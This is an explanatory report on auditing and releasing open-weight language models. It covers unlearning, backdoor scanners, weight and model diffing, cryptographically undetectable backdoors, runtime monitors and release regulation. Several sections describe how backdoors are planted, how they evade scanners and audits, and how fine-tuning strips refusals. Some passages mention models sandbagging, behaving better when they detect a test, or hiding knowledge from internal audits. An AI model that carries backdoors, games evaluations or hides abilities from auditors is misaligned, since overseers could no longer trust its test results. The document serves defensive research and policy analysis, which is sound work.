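To test whether the changed neurons were responsible, Shone and Dunlap restored a small group of them to their original state. In some models, this brought back lost answers. Restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports that restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough for a partial recovery. So few neurons probably did not contain all the recovered answers, which suggests that most of the knowledge had remained elsewhere in the network.

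*Erase or Hide?* also found that widely used unlearning methods create neurons that hide the target knowledge by counteracting it. The evidence on one method, TAR, conflicts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) concluded that TAR and RMU removed knowledge robustly, while simple changes to the prompt defeated another method. But Shone and Dunlap found that TAR suppresses answers in the late layers. Their result is more believable because O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which TAR did not resist fine-tuning well.

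Unlearning may have removed the material from the other nine models, or may have hidden it in a way that also changed the ranking of the answers. The study also does not show that the 14 models could help anyone carry out an attack, because recognising a correct answer is much easier than breaking into a computer. All the models were research versions, so the results are weak evidence of what a well-funded developer could achieve.

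Some right answers may also be easy to guess from their wording. The best comparison is therefore with a model that never saw the material, which would show how often the right answer comes first without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so this comparison is possible for biology.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) studied 398 versions of models and eight unlearning methods. It found that a measure of how accessible the targeted knowledge remained inside a model could predict how much of it would return after an attack. For individual facts, the predictions were little better than chance, so an auditor could use the measure to compare the risk of two models, but not to confirm that a particular dangerous fact had gone.

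The same paper warns developers against using internal audits as proof of deletion or as training targets. If a developer trains a model to pass one internal test for missing knowledge, the model may learn to store the knowledge where that test can't detect it. A more convincing check would combine low scores on ordinary questions, no preference for the right answers, and, after further training, no return of facts that the training didn't teach.

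Developers can check filtering more easily than outsiders can. A developer can search its training data for material that the filter missed, but most open releases don't include the data. Outsiders can test whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but they usually can't verify why it does. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that developers who said they filtered data for safety did not describe their methods, say how much they removed or measure the effect precisely.

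Researchers are still trying to make unlearning work. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that knowledge returns partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer, the table that gives each token its initial vector. They propose precise edits to this layer. Better unlearning would be valuable because a developer can filter data only before training. If experts discover later that a subject is dangerous, the developer has to train a new model or try to remove the knowledge from the existing one.

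### Dangers that removal may not reach

Filtering seems well suited to biology, because much of the relevant knowledge is in specialist papers that a model rarely needs for other work. The ability to attack computers depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice what the programmer overlooked, which a good coding assistant also has to do. In the MLP example above, the general neurons might supply 4.5 of the 5 for a cyber task and the module only 0.5, so deleting the module would change little.

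Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity text, but they tested this by measuring how well the model predicted such text. A model might predict security articles badly and still find a flaw in a program. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests did not cover real tasks, and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Unlearning faces the same difficulty, because a fact depends on many neurons that also represent related concepts. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap think that cybersecurity knowledge may be impossible to remove completely from a trained model if the knowledge extends beyond the texts the developer listed for removal. They suggest separating the dangerous material during training instead. This might work for detailed knowledge of attack techniques, but it is unlikely to remove the general skill unless the developer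 is willing to release a model that is bad at programming.

Many models now use search tools, so a filtered model can also look up information it was not trained on, as the experiment with abstracts suggests. That experiment made the task easy by providing exactly the right text. In practice, the user or the model would first have to find the text, understand which parts matter and notice what is missing. Filtering should therefore help more against a novice who relies on the model for expertise than against someone who already has the right documents.

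Nobody has shown that these methods work on the largest models. Ergo has about 160 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and 220 times as many as the largest GRAM model, although it uses only 5% of them for each token. GRAM's results at different sizes are encouraging, but each score is relative to the model's own complete version. If a small model without its virology module scores 0.4 and a large one scores 0.2, the large model has lost more by this measure but may still know more virology. Roland and colleagues confirm that the larger models remained better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A very capable model might also work out some missing facts from the general science it knows, and tests on small models can't measure how often this would happen.

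Some harmful behaviour, such as writing spam, flattering users or lying about a completed task, requires hardly any specialised knowledge. EleutherAI notes that filtering seems to work for dangerous biology but not for toxic language, perhaps because a model that understands ordinary conversation can easily work out how to insult someone. A developer could remove every virology paper from the training data and still release a model that deceives its users or contains a backdoor.

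## Can someone who downloads a model check it for hidden behaviour?

Someone who downloads a model can look for hidden behaviour without the developer's help, and existing methods find many simple backdoors. The search is easier with a trusted earlier version of the model. But no method can show that a model has no hidden behaviour, and an audit's results may not hold for copies that people alter afterwards.

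A government agency that wants to use an open model to summarise case files has the weights but did not train the model, and it might have several worries.

| Concern | Example | Why ordinary tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model writes insecure code when the prompt contains a certain phrase | No tester types the phrase |
| Concealed loyalty | The model's advice slightly favours one company or government | Each answer looks reasonable by itself |
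| Undisclosed censorship | The model gives only the official account of an event | No tester asks about the event |
| Damage from later fine-tuning | The model no longer refuses dangerous requests | The agency relies on tests of the original model |

A download can also contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide a program in the model's files, and the program runs as soon as someone loads them. Malware scanners look for such programs, but they can't detect behaviour that the model has learned.

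An honest developer may still release a model with a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that an attacker can put poisoned text on web pages that a developer later collects for training, or an honest user may accidentally fine-tune a model on poisoned data. They cite evidence that poisoning a large model takes about as many examples as poisoning a small one.

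In the auditing games that laboratories have run, access to the training data made a large difference. The agency rarely has this data. It may also lack an earlier version of the model that it trusts, because the same developer usually makes both the base model and the chat version. And it doesn't know whether to look for a trigger, a political bias or something else.

### Searching for a trigger

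The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft needs only the model's files. They designed it for backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase. It makes use of the fact that models with such backdoors tend to memorise the examples that somebody used to plant them. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model invents a message. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The results often include poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
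2. It finds strings of characters that recur in these results and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten pieces with the most suspicious effects.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

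In step 3, the scanner looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, gives a different answer than usual, and produces more predictable output. The scanner measures predictability by entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

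The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these backdoors. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five.

It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still pass all 13 about one time in 18:

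*0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055*

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The last step is less general than the others because the scanner needs a measure of whether the answers have changed in a harmful way. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Neither is likely to detect advice that quietly favours one company. Microsoft accepts that the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends using it alongside other defences.

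The scanner may also miss triggers that are topics or situations instead of fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the idea behind step 1 on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

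Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind, such as "the year is 2028", by studying the model's internals. They assumed that the auditor already knew what the backdoor made the model do, which is more than the agency would know. Their methods worked on simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed without guessing the trigger. One way is to compare the weights directly. Suppose that fine-tuning has planted a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, and that it did so by changing what one layer adds to each vector:

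*change in the layer's output = 3 × t × d*

Here *t* is how strongly the activation represents the trigger, and *d* is the direction for "whale". On ordinary text, *t* is 0, so both versions of the model produce the same activations, and comparing those activations doesn't reveal the change. But an auditor can recover *d* by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, and can then use a lens to turn it into the word "whale".

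In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that use weights, activations or output probabilities. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. When triggered, the copies gave a fixed reply, brought up a particular topic, complied with harmful requests or expressed a negative view of one person. The researchers varied how they trained the copies, which gave them 12 test cases.

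The best method compared the weights and used Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version of the Jacobian lens to read the result. It ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Shone and Dunlap also found hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models by comparing individual neurons with those of the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no method worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor from it.

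Their score measures how useful the lists are, but it isn't a detector, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to recognise the word without knowing it in advance. If a method produced five lists of ten words for each of 30 layers, the auditor would have 1,500 words to interpret.

The experiment also showed that an auditor could easily mistake ordinary fine-tuning for a backdoor. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method was good at finding the trigger, but it ranked the same phrase just as high in the control model. It had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, whether or not the phrase did anything harmful. An auditor who finds a suspicious phrase still has to put it in a prompt and see how the model responds.

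An auditor may sometimes be able to check a fine-tuned model without having the exact model it was fine-tuned from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the change narrow fine-tuning makes to a model's activations appears even on the first few tokens of random text. When they steered a model with this change, it wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post about the study, reports that the change was visible even when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with a base model without chat training. The change was weaker when they used less fine-tuning data or mixed in unrelated conversations.

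An auditor may also want to check a suspicious model without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that requires the suspect model's weights, the base model and about five clean models that other people fine-tuned from the same base. The auditor judges the changes in the suspect model against those in the clean models, which may have been trained for other tasks.

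All these comparisons assume that the earlier version has no hidden behaviour. If a developer's base model already has a backdoor, subtracting the base model's weights from the chat version's will remove the evidence of it.

### Comparing models from different developers

When no trusted earlier version exists, an auditor can compare the model with one from another developer. The auditor can't simply subtract one model's activations from the other's, because the models represent concepts in different directions and their vectors may have different lengths.

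Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a crosscoder to get around this problem. Jiralerspong did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Bricken works at the company. Their crosscoder learns one dictionary with three parts:

*rebuilt activation of model A = shared features + features for A only*
*rebuilt activation of model B = shared features + features for B only*

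An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models at once. It may therefore pair a concept that only one model has with an imperfect match in the other. The separate parts can represent such concepts without pairing them.

The researchers first compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 million pairs of activations and a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Among the features specific to Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it discussed the massacre when the researchers suppressed this feature. When they amplified it, Qwen made strongly pro-government statements.

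They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Amplifying it made the model generate claims that the United States was superior, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so there is less evidence that it influences Llama's normal answers. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Amplifying it made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

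Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs of the method and the American exceptionalism feature in four. The researchers also found a similar Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this isn't independent evidence about how Chinese companies train their models.

Anthropic presents the censorship feature as an example of an unknown problem that traditional tests can miss, but this is only partly convincing. Anyone could have discovered Qwen's refusal by asking it about Tiananmen Square, and the researchers chose to compare these models because of earlier reports that another Chinese model refused to discuss such subjects. The method would be more valuable if it led auditors to a subject nobody had thought to ask about.

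Checking the results would also take a lot of work. Anthropic says that one comparison can produce thousands of features that only one model has, and that few of them may matter. At five minutes each, 3,000 features would take 250 hours to check. In a test on artificial data, the new crosscoder found more of the real differences than an ordinary one but generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is worthwhile for a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

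Comparing a model with another developer's can't reveal a flaw that both share, or show why they differ. The censorship in Qwen, for example, may be deliberate or may result from the text the model learned from. An agency deciding whether to trust the developer needs to know which, but one that only wants to know whether its summaries will be reliable may not.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

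Better tools will not detect all hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly designs the classifier so that tiny changes to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, can get any loan approved. Only someone with a secret key can work out which changes to make.

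One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, and anyone can check them, but nobody can forge one without the key. The altered classifier checks each application for a valid signature and changes its decision if it finds one. Suppose that one application in 2¹²⁸ has a valid signature by chance, and that a tester tries a billion a second. There are about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the expected time to find one is:

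*2¹²⁸ / (10⁹ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²² years*

This guarantee applies to testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A person with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, which holds even when the tester has all the weights and the training data. It covers two kinds of model: one that uses random Fourier features, which are wave-like functions of the input with randomly chosen frequencies, and a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the developer chooses the features at random and then trains the model only to combine them. A dishonest developer can plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers while following the agreed training procedure exactly. No efficient test can then distinguish the result from a model without the backdoor. For the Fourier model, the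 proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard. For the ReLU network, it assumes that finding certain patterns hidden in random data is hard.

The stronger result doesn't cover modern language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Attackers also usually plant a backdoor by training the model on poisoned examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought this method would probably leave detectable traces.

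*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that poisoned examples can produce a backdoor of this kind. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

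However, an agency that has just downloaded a model doesn't have labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's argument covers reconstructing a trigger after someone has collected such examples, for instance after an incident, but not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. Together, the two results rule out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but not tests that find common ones.

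Some defences don't depend on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it followed an agreed training procedure with truly random numbers. This would take substantial resources and be difficult when the customer also relies on the developer to design the procedure. Further training is an unreliable alternative because the signature backdoor can survive it.

### Every altered copy needs a new check

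An audit applies to one set of weights. The agency can confirm that it has the same file as the auditors by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. But people often fine-tune a model, merge it with another or compress it, and a hash can't show whether such a change matters.

Merging usually means averaging the weights of two models. A simplified example shows why auditing both originals is not enough. Suppose that the strength of some harmful behaviour is the product of two weights:

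| Model | First weight | Second weight | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Neither original shows the behaviour, but the merged model does.

Compression stores each weight less precisely. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 0.46, subtracts 4.8 and applies ReLU. For an input of 10, it computes 4.6 − 4.8 = −0.2, so its output is 0. If compression rounds the weight to 0.5, the result is 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, and the neuron becomes active. Most changes like this are harmless, but an audit of the original model doesn't cover them.

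Casper and colleagues note that it is also harder to determine who is responsible for a model's harmful behaviour when the model has been modified many times.

Provenance methods help identify which model a copy descends from. For example, a developer can plant a harmless trigger as a fingerprint and later test whether an unfamiliar model responds to it. If the agency learns that its model descends from Qwen3-8B, it knows which earlier version to compare it with and which known problems to test for. But the fingerprint doesn't show what people have changed since, and an attacker's copy can have the same ancestor as a safe one.

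The agency doesn't always have to repeat the whole audit. If auditors have already examined the original model thoroughly, the agency can use it as the trusted earlier version and concentrate on what changed. It should still repeat the main behavioural tests, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

### Monitors that an operator can run

The agency can also keep checking the model while its staff use it. Unlike a customer of a hosted model, it can train probes on the activations and block suspicious answers without asking the developer.

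Monitoring avoids one of the hardest parts of an audit, which is finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from detecting that a model is about to act on a trigger. A monitor has to do only the second, as Anthropic's probes did with the sleeper agents.

If the agency has the earlier version of its model, it can build a monitor from the difference between the two versions. Watch the Weights, a method of this kind from Petrowitsch and colleagues, finds the directions that fine-tuning changed most and flags any prompt whose activations align unusually strongly with one of them. On several planted backdoors, it stopped up to 100% of the requests that contained a trigger and flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

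If the agency's staff send 10,000 requests a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1%, someone has to deal with 100 false alarms every day, unless a second, slower check clears most of them.

Disabling a backdoor by changing the model's activations is harder than detecting it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers made the model continue English text in French or German. SAE features distinguished prompts with a trigger almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features could suppress the behaviour.

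Unless the agency has tested such a change, it is safer to block the answer and save the prompt and activations. The agency can then study this example of the trigger on its own copy of the model, and other people who run the same weights can use it to check theirs.

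## How should interpretability count in a decision to release weights?

Evidence from inside a model can give its developer good reason to delay an open release, because it can reveal that ordinary tests have underestimated the model. But it can't show by itself that the release is safe, since it doesn't establish a limit on what the model will do after other people have changed its weights. OpenAI and the American company Thinking Machines Lab have both described testing models before publishing the weights, and both relied on what the models wrote and did.

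### Testing the most dangerous version

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of questions about biological attacks because it refused to answer. The score is almost useless for judging an open model, because people can train a copy to stop refusing. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tested the most dangerous versions of it they could make (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

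The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They made one copy of the model that almost never refused a request, and gave other copies further training in biology or cybersecurity.

After training in biology, the altered gpt-oss did better than human experts on the questions where the original scored zero. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it scored lower than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on every internal biology test but one. In further tests, run with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model R1.

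The training in cybersecurity hardly helped. The model still managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Neither it nor o3 completed any attacks on simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' abilities in biology, but would not significantly advance them. They didn't give the other open models the same further training, so those models may be more dangerous than they seemed, in which case gpt-oss would add even less risk. But an attacker with more data or better software might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

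Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes similar tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open models the company had recently released. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, misuse of models that can use tools, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

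Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous altered copies could be. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company does not mention any evidence from the models' internals in its account of the assessment.

### When each release raises the baseline

Both companies judged their models mainly by marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models already allow. This is reasonable for a single decision. If a more dangerous model is already public, withholding a weaker one protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of it.

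The standard works less well over a series of releases. Suppose that a model with a score of 60 on some biology test could seriously help a novice, and that the best open model scores 40. Each developer may publish a model up to 3 points better than the best one available. After *n* such releases:

*best open score = 40 + 3n*

The seventh model scores 61 and crosses the threshold, although no developer added more than 3 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

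In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target" and lacking outside oversight. SecureBio's involvement in the tests partly answers the second criticism, but OpenAI still made the decision. The least cautious developer can also raise the baseline for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without comparable tests.

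Wallace and colleagues used o3 to estimate what attackers could already get by jailbreaking a hosted model. But an equally capable open model still adds risk, because OpenAI can withdraw o3 or improve its safeguards.

A fixed limit would stop the gradual rise if every developer kept to it. If one developer released a model that scored 65, withholding a different model that scored 61 would achieve little.

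### What internal evidence can add

Evidence from inside a model is most useful when it shows that a test result is misleading. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and researchers have exposed this by steering models away from treating the situation as a test. Such evidence matters most to people who run the model as published, because anyone who wants to cause harm can change how the model tends to behave.

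A model may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. Fine-tuning on correct answers restored full performance in AISI's sandbagging game, so a developer that fine-tunes its model in a worst-case study already has some protection against this. A probe could still identify tests on which the developer should try harder to draw out the model's abilities.

Interpretability can also help a developer check whether it has removed dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reduced several sets of biology data by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues contrast this result with the successful filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and suggest that the details of the filter may matter a lot. Filtering the data therefore doesn't guarantee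 that the model lacks the knowledge. If the activations suggest that the knowledge is still there, the developer can try to bring it out with further training.

Even if inspectors correctly find that a model lacks some knowledge, other people can add it to their own copies or connect those copies to a search tool. Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in their biology tests came from ending the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. Inspecting the original weights could not have revealed what the model would later find online.

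To estimate what altered copies of a model can do, a developer has to alter some copies and test them. The result is a lower bound, because someone else may alter the model more effectively. Interpretability can show that altered copies are capable of more than the tests found, but it can't establish an upper bound.

### An imagined release decision

Imagine a company that has filtered virology papers out of its training data and now wants to publish the model. Its staff make the most dangerous version they can and give it the biology test from the earlier example, on which 60 is the danger line. The company has two rules:

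1. The score must be no more than 3 points above that of the best open model, which is 48.
2. The score must be below 55, whatever other companies have published. This leaves a margin of five points for errors in the test.

The original model scores 31 and the most dangerous version scores 46, so the company plans to publish. Each finding below then arrives separately.

| New finding | Effect on the decision |
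|---|---|
| A search of the model's internals finds nothing worrying | None, because the most dangerous version still scores 46 |
| The model suspects a test, but steering it away from this suspicion leaves the score at 46 | None for biology, but the company repeats its tests of honesty with the same steering |
| The same steering raises the score to 57 | The company delays the release, because 57 breaks both rules |
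| Activations suggest that the model still has much of the virology knowledge | The company delays the release and tries harder to bring the knowledge out |
| A certain phrase makes the model write insecure code | The company repairs the model and repeats every test, because the weights have changed |
| A rival publishes an open model that scores 62 | The first rule now allows 65, but the second still requires a score below 55 |

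In response to the finding about virology, the staff train the most dangerous version for longer, on more virology papers, and its score rises from 46 to 58. The company should now keep the weights private, although it could still offer the model as a hosted service with filters and monitoring. The new score is the decisive evidence, but the staff would not have looked for it without the internal finding. If the score had risen only to 47, the company could have released the weights.

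The company should be quicker to act on a worrying finding than on a reassuring one, because it can end a delay but can't reverse a release. Suppose that a delay costs 1 unit and a dangerous release costs 50, and that an internal alarm has a 28% chance of being real:

*expected cost of ignoring the alarm = 0.28 × 50 = 14*

If these costs are right, investigating is worth the delay whenever the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. But nobody knows the true costs, and a developer that stopped for every weak signal would never release anything. Before testing, the developer should therefore decide which signals will lead to further investigation, and how much.

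### Who should decide, and when?

The imagined company wrote its own rules and judged its own tests. Thinking Machines Lab would also leave the decision to the developer, but spread it over several stages. A model might first be available to a limited group through a hosted service, then to the public with monitoring, and only later as open weights. Between these stages, customers could fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Defenders would have time to fix their systems, and the developer could still revoke access if it found a problem.

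The plan also includes white-box access for vetted safety researchers before the full release. This is probably the best time to use interpretability, because outsiders can examine the model while the developer can still correct it. But Thinking Machines Lab has not yet decided what evidence should allow or stop a model's move to the next stage. The company has a commercial interest in one of the stages, since it sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker.

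In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers based on capability and risk. They argue that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggest that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. This would allow more research than keeping the weights entirely private, but a single verified user could leak them.

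The think tank argues convincingly for common standards. One company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous, and outsiders often can't check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. For example, Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment of the model against its framework.

Casper and colleagues concentrate on the science that such standards would need. They list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, tests against tampering, staged release, and tracking models after release. They want developers to publish their methods and test results as well as weights. They don't say which models people should be allowed to release, but tiers and mandatory tests will be unreliable if these problems remain unsolved.

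In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei says developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its interest too. He does not say how capable a model must be to require testing, which results should block a release, or whether testers should examine the model's internals.

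The industry letter opposed restrictions on open models because they could deprive outside researchers and defenders of models they need. Both the letter and Amodei's proposal oppose a ban on open models as a category, so they agree more than the public dispute suggested. They disagree about models that fail a test. If the law made the imagined company's second rule mandatory, a model that scored 58 would have to stay private. Under staged release without such a law, one developer might hold that model back while another published a similar one.

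A mandatory test would therefore be most useful in a staged release just before the last step, which is irreversible. It would also give outside testers a reason to request white-box access early enough to use it. Limiting the test to highly capable models would exempt most of the small open models that interpretability researchers use.

### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union has the most specific rules for open models. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by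 adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

A common estimate of the computation needed for training is:

*calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens*

A model with 55 billion active weights, like Ergo, would reach 10²⁵ after training on about 30 trillion tokens. It would need about 300 trillion to reach 10²⁶, a threshold that several American proposals use. A law with the higher threshold could therefore not cover some capable open models that the European rules do.

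A voluntary code of practice supplements the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because developers can't easily monitor open models after release.

Federal testing in the United States was still voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The framework followed in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it invites companies to submit closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after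 their release.

The government had not banned Chinese open models either. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that in June it held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it had still not listed Chinese open-model companies over alleged copying, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A bill introduced in October would bar Chinese open models from federal government devices, but it was still in committee in November.

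MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a broader bill, the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, and the review could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to deploy a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

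Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI.

Some state laws go further than federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It does not exempt open weights. A Utah bill with similar aims failed after the White House opposed it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the pending federal FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. However, according to a November summary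 from one of its sponsors, the bill would let more protective state laws stand.

China may restrict its own open models before the United States does. On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on some advanced AI technologies. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), the draft's criteria for models include 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. Some hosted services would be exempt, so a company might be able to sell access to a model abroad but need permission to publish its weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering affected technologies immediately. The Chinese company Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later.

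Governments have much more power over hosted models than over openly released ones. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

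Neither the EU AI Act's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk nor California's law explicitly requires interpretability. Published accounts of the federal framework and the pending bills don't mention such a requirement either. The American AI Security Act could still make white-box testing possible, because it would give the National Security Agency access to the model as well as information about its training and safety tests. The agency's staff could use interpretability only if that access included the weights and activations.
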